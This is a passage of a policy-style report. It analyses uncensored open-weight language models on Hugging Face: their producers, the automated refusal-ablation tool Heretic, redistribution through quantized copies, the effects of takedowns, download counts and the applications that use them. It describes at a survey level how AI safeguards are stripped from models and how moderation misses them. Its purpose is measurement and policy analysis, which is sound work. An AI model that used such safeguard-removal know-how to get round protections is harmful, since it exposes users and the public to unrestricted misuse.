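| Most prolific | 22 | About 49 | 31% |
| Others with more than one model | About 390 | About 4.5 | 50% |
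| A single model | About 640 | 1 | 19% |

Production is less concentrated than it first appears, because the top 22 accounts made less than a third of the originals. Sokhansanj's figure of 1,303 accounts also includes accounts that only repackage other people's models, so it is not a second estimate of the number of producers.

The prolific accounts work in different ways. Besides its many Qwen derivatives, huihui-ai has often modified models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. MuXodious started much later and used the automated tool to modify models from 72 base families in 79 days, though this count divides families more finely than the table above. SicariusSicariiStuff has published since January 2024 and fine-tunes models on data with the refusals filtered out.

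Most producers seem to be individuals or small teams, though Sokhansanj inferred this mainly from the names of repositories. A few are businesses. Lin and colleagues mention WhiteRabbitNeo and OpenVoid AI, companies that have each uploaded several series of uncensored models for offensive cybersecurity. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid the maker of the Dolphin series to produce an uncensored version of a 24-billion-weight Mistral model.

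### What automation changed

The number of uncensored models was growing well before anyone automated their creation. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. Sokhansanj saw growth slow later in 2025 and attributed this to a shortage of notable new base models.

In late 2025, the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates refusal removal. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Producers made about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

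If the 54% holds for the whole period after the release, the tool produced about 183 models a month and other methods about 155. Monthly output rose by 249 models, so the tool explains about three quarters of the increase, or less if people would have made some of its models another way. Output by other methods also grew.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Some people surely switched to the tool from other methods, so some of its models would have been made anyway. But the other methods still produced about 106 originals in November, slightly more than the earlier average, which suggests that there was little switching at first. The baseline is also a 22-month average, so if output was already well above 89 a month by October 2025, the jump was smaller than it looks. The estimate could be too low because 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made, and another 17% are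 ablated models that name no tool. Some of these could have been made with the tool.

New base models are the main rival explanation for the growth. Sokhansanj links earlier bursts to major releases, but does so by looking at a chart, and says the first burst followed Llama 2 and Qwen2 in mid-2023, when Qwen2 actually came out a year later. Developers have also released open-weight models so often since 2023 that almost any burst would follow a release. New releases may well explain part of the growth in other methods. They don't explain why a tool with no recorded output in October made more than half of November's models, and an account that covers 72 base families in 79 days is presumably modifying older models too.

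The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 accounts to over 1,055, with about 90 new producers a month compared with about 30 before. About 49% of the accounts that used the tool stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those that used fine-tuning. 10a Labs takes this to mean that the tool creates repeat producers, but keen hobbyists may also have been the first to try it. The split between Chinese and Western models stayed nearly even, so automation seems to have increased output without much changing which models people modify.

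### Counts after March 2026

Later counts are higher but much less detailed. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from the end of May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. The July figure covers more tags, so the difference between the two doesn't measure growth over those two months. Both figures are well below the 12,182 repositories that 10a Labs had found by March, presumably because many uncensored models lack these tags.

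PulseAugur's *Heretic tool removes Llama 3.3 guardrails, sees 13M downloads*, a machine-written summary of a Financial Times article from May, puts the number of models made with the automated tool at over 3,500. The 10a Labs percentages imply only about 820 originals by early March. With an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, originals and copies together would come to about 2,800 repositories, so the figure of 3,500 is believable if it includes copies. If it counts only originals, producers would have had to make more than 1,000 new ones a month. A later count that separates originals from copies would be needed to tell whether producers kept up the pace of 338 a month.

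The shift in methods toward ablation is clearer. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues found about three trained or fine-tuned uncensored models for every ablated one. By May 2026, ablated models outnumbered those uncensored by other methods, according to a Michigan Public report citing NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

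## How do copies spread, and what does removing an original achieve?

Most uncensored repositories are compressed copies, and redistributors make about 2.4 of these for every original. About a third of the models in one census are also on other websites. So if a producer deletes a popular model, working copies will probably stay online. But nobody has tracked what happens after a deletion, and most of the copies researchers have counted are on Hugging Face, which could take them down too.

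### The accounts that make the copies

Lin and colleagues found 8,644 quantized copies. Of these, 5,595 used K-quant, a family of rounding methods common in GGUF files, and 1,754 used EXL2, a format for graphics cards.

10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that had repackaged an uncensored model. Most are separate from the producers, only 24% of whom also made copies. The five largest are:

| Account | Copies of uncensored models | Share of all 8,164 | Who runs it |
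|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | A team that takes public requests |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | Unknown; the account has since disappeared |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | A student affiliated with "Team mradermacher" |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | About 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers |
| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | Three people with an automated conversion service |

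The top three accounts made 52% of the copies. If RichardErkhov's work counts as part of mradermacher's, one team made 40%. The thousand or so accounts outside the table averaged fewer than four copies each.

Some of this work is semi-automatic, and some starts with a request. mradermacher has a page where people can ask for a GGUF version of any model on the Hub, and 10a Labs counted roughly 3,000 discussions there. Smaller converters are more selective. The owner of *EXL3 Quantization Requests*, a similar page for another format, considers a model's popularity and the computing power available. The owner of *Model Requests* accepts models of up to 12 billion weights, prefers Llama 3 and Mistral models for role-play, and refers requests for larger ones to mradermacher. Popular models are therefore more likely to be copied.

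10a Labs also reports what percentage of each account's output is uncensored, which should show whether the account seeks out such models or converts everything. These percentages look unreliable. The company gives 6% for RichardErkhov, but 364 copies out of more than 26,000 models is 1.4%. It gives 80% for mradermacher, but a visitor in sin2piusc's *Info*, a discussion on the request page, mentions 5,401 models on the account, and 2,905 copies is only 54% of that. The percentages may cover only the models that the company's search returned. mradermacher probably converts many ordinary models too.

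### How many copies a model has

There are 2.4 copies per original on average (8,164 copies of 3,471 originals), but the number varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or 9.4 per original. Without huihui-ai, the average is 1.9.

Two details of the counting also raise the average. First, some of the copies presumably come from merges, which 10a Labs leaves out of the 3,471. Adding its 547 merges to that total lowers the average to 2.0. Second, an account can upload the same model several times. Most models in Triangle104's *Llama*, the account's list of its Llama conversions, have six pages, one for each level of precision. At that rate, the account's 936 copies represent about 156 models. Counting each of those once, with merges still left out, would lower the average to 2.1.

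To know what deletion achieves, we would need the share of originals that have no copies at all, and an average can't provide it. If copies landed on originals purely at random (a Poisson distribution), the share without any would be

$$e^{-2.35} \approx 10\%$$

A more uneven distribution with the same average, the geometric distribution, gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.35} \approx 30\%$$

The real distribution is clearly uneven, so 30% is probably the better guess, and the true share could be higher. 10a Labs could settle this by using its own data to count the originals that have no copies.

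### Copies on other sites

Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 uncensored models on five other sites and found 3,826 of them, or 33%. Nearly all were on OpenCSG (2,473) or Alibaba's ModelScope (1,670). Google's Kaggle had 83, John Snow Labs had 78 and WiseModel had one. The counts add up to more than 3,826 because some models were on several sites.

The team searched each site for every model's author and name, and reports that the model cards there gave Hugging Face as the source. It doesn't report comparing the files. The search would miss copies under new names, so the true share could be higher than 33%. The census also includes compressed copies and models that never had safeguards, so the 33% is not the share of modified originals that have a backup elsewhere.

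Each site decides for itself what to remove. Lin and colleagues sent their findings to Hugging Face and the other five sites, and OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services. The team doesn't report that any site removed a model. It also didn't check some mirrors, including the one on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, which has a copy of the *Model Requests* page.

Neither team searched the registry of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The producer huihui-ai has nearly 100 model pages on Ollama under the name huihui_ai, most of them for ablated models. The most popular, an ablated DeepSeek-R1, comes in 55 variants and had about 673,000 downloads by spring 2026. Deleting the producer's Hugging Face pages would not affect the models on these Ollama pages. But Ollama can also download files directly from Hugging Face, with commands like the one on the page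 for TimeCold's *mytextmodel*. Those commands stop working for new users when the Hugging Face page is removed, so Ollama is only partly an independent source.

### What Hugging Face bans and what it only labels

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an archive of companies' terms, records no change up to October 2026. The policy bans any sexual content involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it also bans non-consensual sexual content, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes further bans on malicious code, content designed for breaking into computer systems, and abuses of the service such as filling repositories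 with excessive data. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks these rules, or suspend or close the account.

None of the bans ConductAtlas lists covers removing a model's refusals. The closest rule requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. An uncensored model might break this rule, depending on what counts as an appropriate step. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* says that Hugging Face also reserves the right to act on new kinds of risk. So the company could probably remove many uncensored models under its present policy, but it doesn't ban them as a class. This fits Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which favours settling disputes between users and uploaders and "intervening only when necessary".

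The tag "Not-For-All-Audiences" is a content warning, but Lin and colleagues, who found it on 1,916 of their models (16.52%), wrongly took it to mean that Hugging Face had flagged them for violating its policy. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the tag as a way to spare visitors violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. Uploaders can add it to the model card's metadata, and visitors then get a pop-up that they can click through or switch off in their settings. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines*, from September 2026, still describes a voluntary tag and a message on the page.

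Hugging Face's staff sometimes ask for the tag. In no-mad's *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a staff member proposes it to a model's owner. Other users can propose it too, and owners can refuse. One user suggested the tag for an ablated image model in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*, and the owner closed the suggestion. If that user was right about the guidelines, leaving the tag off would violate them. The 16.52% mostly reflects how uploaders label their models, not how many Hugging Face has found in breach. The other 9,682 lack the tag, but that doesn't mean the company has reviewed and approved them.

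### Whether it acts before a report

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face intervenes only when users report something. Reports are a large part of the system. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion on it, and that staff also handle private reports. In no-mad's *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member tells the owner of a web app that a private report led to the app being flagged, and offers to reinstate it once the owner removes the offending images or adds safeguards. For models that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face lists options short of deletion, such as making a model less visible or asking its owner to restrict access.

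But some checks don't depend on reports. The security company Protect AI scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety. In *Unban me, please*, a user whose account had been restored says the ban apparently came from a filter that scans Spaces, the web apps on the site. A Hugging Face spokesperson told the news site Transformer, for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that staff are always working to identify violations, including those that users report. None of this involves checking whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests, so Lin and colleagues may well be right about uncensored models in particular.

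Automatically checking what a model will produce is feasible, at least for images. After publishing *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of image-editing apps on Hugging Face, AI Forensics built a prototype that finds apps capable of making non-consensual nude images.

Lin and colleagues consider large-scale testing of language models impractical because each model takes at least ten minutes to install. At ten minutes each, one machine would need 13 years to install the 700,000 models they cite. Installing the 17,104 candidates from their own search would take one machine about four months, or 20 machines six days, plus the time to run the test prompts. Hugging Face could therefore test likely uncensored models without testing the whole Hub, though its policy gives it no obvious reason to.

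### The disappearance of Triangle104

Some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data in March 2026, Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs uses the case to illustrate takedowns but doesn't give a reason for it, and neither Hugging Face nor the account's owner seems to have explained it publicly. Hugging Face may have objected to the content or the volume of files, or the owner may have closed the account.

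It is also unclear which copies survive. 10a Labs notes in its table of redistributors that the account's models are gone, but later writes that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". Both can be true only if other accounts have copies of the same models. The company doesn't list any such copies or report looking for them.

Some copies by other accounts probably exist. Triangle104 had converted an ablated version of Llama 3.1 8B, and concedo's *GGUFDumps* contained a file with the same model name before the removal. Several accounts, including Triangle104, had made a total of 73 copies of the Dolphin model that Venice.ai commissioned. If Triangle104 made its usual six, others made the remaining 67. Less popular models may have had no other converter, in which case anyone who wants a compressed version will have to make one. That isn't hard while the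 original is online, since Hugging Face hosts a conversion tool.

Triangle104 mainly repackaged other people's work, and the producers' own pages stayed up when the account went down, so the case can't show what happens when an original disappears.

### What is left when an original goes

10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability, based on the number of copies that existed when it collected its data. It did not track what happened after any original was removed, including whether the copies stayed up or whether people found them.

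Removing the original of a popular model would probably make little difference to most users, because many of them want a compressed copy in the first place. In floatingtowel27's *Models*, a user's list of models on the Hub, the original WizardLM-7B-Uncensored has 332 downloads, while a GGUF copy from the redistributor TheBloke has 14,400.

Ablated models are also easy to replace, even when nobody has copied them. In the invented Larch family, deleting Larch-8B-abliterated would leave no exact copy, since Nightlark-8B contains only half of the edit. But Larch-8B would still be online, and somebody could ablate it again with an automated program. A fine-tune is harder to replace because remaking it requires the training data and more computing time.

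Losing an original does cause some problems. Quantization permanently discards information, so people who want to merge or fine-tune the model from a quantized copy would start from a less accurate version. Some services also depend on files that somebody else controls. In *Model Consoles*, a discussion about the app store Olares Market, a user reports that a model stopped working there after its developer deleted one compressed file from Hugging Face. The store had to withdraw that version temporarily, although its staff called the situation rare.

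A bigger problem for the conclusion is that it depends on who removes the original. All 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face. A producer who deletes a page can't delete other people's copies, but Hugging Face can, and the base_model field would help it find many of them. 10a Labs failed to resolve the origin of only 6.3% of the repositories, although knowing that a copy descends from Llama doesn't identify its immediate parent. Lin and colleagues found no copies of two thirds of their models on the five other sites. Some of those models may be on Ollama or under different names, but a thorough removal by Hugging Face would probably make many of the obscure ones hard to find.

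Hugging Face could also focus on the accounts that redistribute models. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point of the system and notes that closing the three largest of these accounts would have removed 52% of the copies. The effect might not last, because other accounts could convert the originals again.

The closest thing to a follow-up study of a removal concerns image models. Civitai, a site for sharing them, changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. For 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter searched Hugging Face using researchers' list of the deleted models and found more than 5,000 of them, or roughly 10%. At least one prolific uploader had ties to a project to archive Civitai's models, according to Transformer. Researchers could use the same method for uncensored language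 models by checking how many of the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs collected have since disappeared, and how many of those still have a working copy.

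## How much are they downloaded and used?

By September 2025, Hugging Face had recorded about 43 million downloads of uncensored models, only slightly more than a single popular Qwen model had. A second census implies 179 million, but seven ordinary models whose developers released them without safeguards account for two fifths of that. Merges received just over 1% of downloads of the Hub's most popular models in 2025. These figures don't measure the number of users, since studies of applications show that a website can serve thousands of people from a single download.

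### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub measures downloads by counting requests for a particular file, usually config.json, which describes the model's layout. This way, a model whose weights fill ten files isn't counted ten times. But every request for the chosen file counts, including a HEAD request, which asks for details such as the file's size without fetching its contents. Software often sends HEAD requests to check that a stored copy is current, so loading the same model every morning can raise the count without a new download. The count therefore doesn't show how many people downloaded a model or how many downloads were completed.

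Under a separate rule, the Hub counts every GGUF file downloaded (the usual format for quantized copies), because each one normally works on its own. Someone who clones a repository with six levels of precision adds six downloads, although Hugging Face notes that most people fetch just one. The count is stricter for datasets, where everything that one IP address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

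The invented Larch family shows how far downloads and users can diverge:

| Event | Downloads added | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| One person downloads Nightlark-8B and runs it offline for a year | 1 | 1 |
| One person clones all six files of Nightlark-8B-GGUF | 6 | 1 |
| A company loads Larch-8B on 200 new cloud machines a day for 30 days | 6,000 | Unknown |
| A chat website downloads Larch-8B-abliterated once and serves it to the public | 1 | Perhaps 10,000 |

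Automated jobs like the company's are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. vLLM, a program that runs language models, downloads it automatically as part of its software tests. Hugging Face's own services have also inflated the numbers. In the thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why an unused private model had 11 downloads, and a reply confirmed that the site's hosted demo raised the counter whenever it loaded a model. The thread is old, and the site may have changed this since.

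The counter can also show zero downloads for a repository without a recognised configuration file, even when people have fetched its weights, according to an answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. Users in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* saw all-time totals fall from one day to the next, perhaps because Hugging Face had revised its figures.

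Outside hosting is probably the largest gap in the Hub's download count, because once a company has its own copy of a model, its customers' use isn't counted. Several dozen companies host uncensored models on their own websites. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* treats outside hosting as a minor problem for these models because OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, offered only one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025, but that figure leaves out companies' own websites.

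### Three ways to correct the count

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs to build a better measure. They count each user at most once a day and leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads. More than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub at the time fell below that threshold, and the remaining 851,000 received 97.6% of downloads.

The daily limit removes only some of the repeat downloads. If the company's 200 cloud machines appeared in the logs as a single user, its 6,000 downloads would fall to 30, but a job that runs every day would still count once a day.

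The second correction is meant to exclude downloads of old models that outdated software keeps loading. For some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. They reason that better or more efficient versions usually appear within that time. The rule removes a lot of automated traffic, but it also discards genuine use of any model that stays popular for more than a year.

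The third step is a choice about credit. When somebody downloads a derivative, the download can count for the derivative or for the model it came from. Longpre and colleagues consider both valid and use each for different questions. Horwitz and colleagues propose a related measure, which adds the downloads of all a model's descendants to its own. With made-up numbers for the Larch family, it works like this:

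| Repository | Its own downloads | Including descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Larch-8B | 10,000 | 15,800 |
| Larch-8B-abliterated | 2,000 | 5,300 |
| Larch-8B-Story | 500 | 3,800 |
| Nightlark-8B | 300 | 3,300 |
| Nightlark-8B-GGUF | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Nightlark-8B looks unpopular in the first column because nearly everyone who wants it downloads the compressed copy. This is common on the real Hub. Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with at least one child had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. The second column is useful for judging a model's influence, but adding up its entries counts some downloads more than once, giving 31,200 when the family has only 15,800. Merges make the double counting worse, since each download of Nightlark counts for both of its parents.

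The totals for uncensored models below come from the Hub's public counter, without any of these corrections.

### Two totals

Sokhansanj's census recorded 43,066,092 downloads up to 9 September 2025. Download data were missing for 837 of its 8,608 repositories, or 9.7%. The others averaged about 5,500 downloads each. Sokhansanj gives 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, an ordinary chat model that many people run on their own computers. The gap in human use between Qwen and the average repository in the census may be smaller than these figures suggest, because developers are more likely to build standard models like Qwen into automated jobs.

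It is possible to put a rough ceiling on the uncensored share of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, after removing same-day repeats. Sokhansanj's 43 million still includes such repeats, so the true share should be below

$$\frac{43.1 \text{ million}}{2.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 2\%$$

The ceiling would be 2.5% if calculated with the figure of 1.7 billion in the same paper's introduction. It could also be a little higher if the repositories without data were popular.

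Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each of their 11,598 models, with data up to July 2025. Multiplying the two gives about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total. But ten models account for 85 million of these:

| Models | Number | Downloads | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI's own releases of Mistral 7B | 3 | 42.5 million | 24% |
| EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J | 4 | 30.1 million | 17% |
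| Zephyr, Pygmalion and StarChat, all fine-tunes | 3 | 12.5 million | 7% |
| Everything else | 11,588 | 94.3 million | 53% |

None of the ten is a merge or a refusal-ablated model. The first seven are in the census because it includes models that never had safeguards. They are mostly old, and researchers and programmers have built them into a lot of software. The one-year window is meant to filter out downloads of such models.

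The average therefore overstates how often a typical uncensored model is downloaded. Only 7.91% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so at least 92% were below the average. Lin and colleagues also report that 25 models had more than a million downloads each. Subtracting the top ten models' downloads and at least a million for each of the next 15 leaves at most 79 million for the other 11,573, an average of under 7,000 each, which is much closer to Sokhansanj's 5,500.

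Users' "likes" on the Hub give a different ranking from downloads. The ten most liked models in the census include three that their makers uncensored by further training: r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 (2,167 likes), dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b (1,231) and WizardLM-13B-Uncensored (585). None of the three is among the ten most downloaded. Likes may be a better sign of human interest, because a person has to click to like a model, while software can download one automatically. But likes are scarce, averaging seven per model.

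### A few accounts serve most of the downloads

Downloads are heavily concentrated among a few of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's census.

| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of downloads | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| First to fifth | 60.6% | 26.1 million |
| Sixth to tenth | 16.2% | 7.0 million |
| 11th to 20th | 9.0% | 3.9 million |
| The other 1,283 | 14.2% | 6.1 million |

The top 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories but received 85.8% of the downloads. Their repositories averaged about 8,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for other accounts' repositories.

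The abstract of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* mistakenly attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of providers, whereas the main text attributes 60.6% to the top five. The main text must be right, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and if the top 20 served 85.8% of downloads, the top 65 must have served at least that share. 10a Labs repeats the error and adds another, citing the study as finding that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the uncensored *models* rather than of downloads.

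Downloads are also concentrated on the Hub as a whole. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, 50 organisations and individuals receive 80.22% of all downloads, so the concentration among uncensored models doesn't need a special explanation.

The largest account, the redistributor mradermacher, had over 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total, from its 1,593 repositories. But the same study reports that all quantized repositories together had 10.1% of downloads, and that all GGUF repositories had 2.76 million. These figures seem inconsistent, because a single account can't have more downloads than the whole category it belongs to. The lower figures may cover only a month, since Hugging Face publishes both monthly and all-time counts. Until somebody resolves this, the study's conclusion that people mostly download full-precision models is unreliable.

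### Counts for individual models

Ablated models can reach large audiences outside Hugging Face. Ollama showed 188,600 downloads in June 2026 for huihui-ai's ablated version of Qwen3. That figure combines 74 versions, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, so it doesn't show whether people mostly run small versions on laptops or large ones on servers.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Site and date | Downloads |
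|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-β | Fine-tuning | Hugging Face, July 2025 | 6.9 million |
| pygmalion-6b | Fine-tuning | Hugging Face, July 2025 | 3.0 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, ablated | Refusal ablation | Ollama, spring 2026 | About 673,000 |
| Qwen3, ablated | Refusal ablation | Ollama, June 2026 | 188,600 |

The two sites' figures aren't directly comparable because Hugging Face counts each repository separately, while Ollama groups many versions on one page. The figures are also from different dates, and the Hugging Face models had been online for much longer.

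For automated ablation as a whole, PulseAugur gives a headline figure of 13 million downloads, presumably for all the models made with Heretic. That averages about 3,700 for each of its 3,500 models, which is plausible compared with Sokhansanj's 5,500 for older models.

### Do people download merges?

Longpre and colleagues have the best data on merges as a group. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, 2,875 different models in all, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators read each model's card and related papers and recorded how the model was made.

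| Share of the sample's downloads | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Quantized models | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The merged share fell by about two thirds while the quantized share grew elevenfold. Merge downloads may still have risen, since these are shares of a growing total. The sample also covers image, speech and other models, so the figures don't give the share for language-model merges alone. It leaves out nearly all the thousands of ordinary merges on the Hub because it includes only models in the week's top 200.

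Horwitz and colleagues' findings initially seem more favorable to merges. They write that merged language models are "frequently exceeding the popularity of their parents". They also found that merges had 30% more influence than unmerged models with the same parent, on the measure that includes descendants' downloads.

Neither finding means that a merge is likely to be popular. The remark about parents describes a map of only the most downloaded 30% of models, which leaves out unsuccessful merges. The map also uses monthly downloads, which favour new models, and a merge is nearly always newer than its parents. The parents are also often hobbyists' fine-tunes with small audiences, so Nightlark could easily have more downloads than Larch-8B-Story and still have far fewer than Larch-8B.

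The 30% advantage is an average, so a few very popular merges could produce it. Hobbyists may also choose parents that are already attracting attention, which would make merging appear to cause a trend that already existed. Horwitz and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't show that merging causes popularity. Their results are compatible with a 1.3% share of downloads, since merges can be popular compared with other hobbyists' models and still be a small part of the Hub's traffic.

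### Websites that run uncensored models

To find out what people do with uncensored models, Lin and colleagues looked for websites that run them. They collected 853 AI applications from seven online directories, two of which list only sexual chatbots. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these down to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text.

The team then tried to identify the model behind each website by reading settings pages and user forums, and by using the sites while monitoring browser traffic for labels such as "model". They succeeded for 65 of the 188 sites, and 52 of those 65 ran at least one openly available uncensored model. The other 123 sites may also use such models, so 52 is a minimum for this sample. The result is weak evidence about AI websites in general, because the team searched specifically for uncensored services.

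Of the 52 sites, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual storytelling. Some offered more than one of these. About 71% of the sites also offered closed models or models with safeguards, so the list doesn't show how much of a site's traffic goes to an uncensored model.

Merges rank much higher here than in the download rankings. The most widely used model was MythoMax-L2-13b, on 18 of the 52 sites, followed by lzlv_70b on 10. Both are 2023 merges of Llama 2 fine-tunes. The one-year window would exclude any downloads MythoMax still receives, although websites were evidently using it long after its first year.

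A model can have far more users than downloads. The role-play site Muah.AI had over 14,000 active users, according to statistics from its Discord community. Lin and colleagues traced two of its models, which the site had renamed "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", to compressed copies of Dolphin models on Hugging Face. The site could have served all its users after downloading each file once. Few of those users may be paying customers. The team found 183 accounts that mentioned buying a membership, which it treats as a minimum.

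About 71% of the 52 sites charged for credits or subscriptions. Nearly half used an uncensored model whose licence forbids commercial use.

### Applications on GitHub

Two teams have searched GitHub for programs that use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of the models in their census and found 1,045 repositories, among which two reviewers agreed on 229 applications. 10a Labs searched much more widely, using model names, application terms, topic tags and the accounts of known developers, and included Chinese and Japanese terms. It kept 1,643 of 44,705 candidates.

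| | Websites, Lin and colleagues | GitHub, Lin and colleagues | GitHub, 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 853 | 1,045 | 44,705 |
| Applications found | 52 | 229 | 1,643 |
| Classed as malicious | 43 (83%) | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

The percentages in the last row depend heavily on definitions. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious, and all 14 GitHub applications they classify as malicious fall into those two categories. They describe most of the others as harmless programs for running a model at home. 10a Labs uses "malicious" for applications designed for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It calls the other 1,232 "ambiguous" and has no category for harmless applications, so a document-processing tool that uses a Dolphin model counts as ambiguous.

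Many of the 411 applications must qualify only under the last part of 10a Labs' definition. The company found 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or storytelling. Even if all of these were malicious, they would make up only 358 of the 411, so at least 53 must be something else, such as general chatbots. The cybersecurity tools are also unlikely to all be malicious, since security professionals attack systems with their owners' permission. As in its census of models, the company didn't check the labels against human judgements. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of applications that advertise a harmful or forbidden purpose.

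Fine-tuned models are more common in these applications than ablated ones. The Dolphin family, whose maker mainly uses fine-tuning, is in 499 of the 1,643 applications (30%), while huihui-ai's models are in 109. But the projects that use huihui-ai's models have 4,264 stars (GitHub's version of likes), an average of about 39 each, compared with about five for the other applications. Most of the 1,643 are probably personal projects that few people besides their developers have tried.

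Developers also seem to prefer models that are easy to install. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama because the growth began before Heretic increased the supply of models. That timing is evidence that Heretic didn't start the growth, but it doesn't show that Ollama did. AI coding assistants were making all kinds of software easier to write in the same period, and 10a Labs doesn't compare its figures with the growth of other AI applications on GitHub.

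GitHub can't show how many people run a program, or whether its author finished it. 10a Labs counts applications that merely recommend an uncensored model, and users can often switch to another in the settings. The count also leaves out private code, and GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the company probably missed many applications in Chinese and Japanese.

Some use is visible only in places such as underground forums. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three of these forums. Most promoted applications, and the rest gave instructions for building one. But the largest group of users may be people who chat with a model on their own computer through a ready-made program such as Ollama. They have no reason to publish code, and after the first download their use leaves no public record.

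## Did merges dominate the open leaderboards?

Around the start of 2024, merges held most of the top places among models with 7 billion weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. Nobody has published merges' share of all submissions, and there is no good evidence that they led among large models. Many of their high scores were inflated because a few of the models they descended from had been trained on test questions.

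### How the leaderboard worked

Hugging Face started the leaderboard in 2023, after its researchers failed to reproduce scores that other developers had published. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a post from June 2024, the company wanted to give every model the same questions in the same order. Anyone could submit a model from the Hub if it ran on a stable version of Hugging Face's software. The company tested submissions on spare machines in its computing cluster and evaluated more than 7,500 models in about a year. The site had over 2 million visitors in ten months.

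The first version ranked models by their average score on six tests:

- ARC, school science questions;
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage;
- MMLU, the broad test of knowledge;
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions;
- Winogrande, which asks what a word in a sentence refers to;
- GSM8K, school maths problems.

The questions were public, so they could end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. This is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score.

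In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests. It said that they had become too easy, that some contained errors, and that people had fine-tuned models on data that included GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions. It also rescaled the scores so that random guessing would earn nothing:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

On GPQA, a new test of expert-level science with four options per question, chance is 25%, so a raw score of 33.6% was rescaled to 11.4. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The best 7B models (about 7 billion weights) scored around 75 on the old version, while the first model to lead the new one, a Qwen model ten times their size, scored 43.

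### The share of submissions

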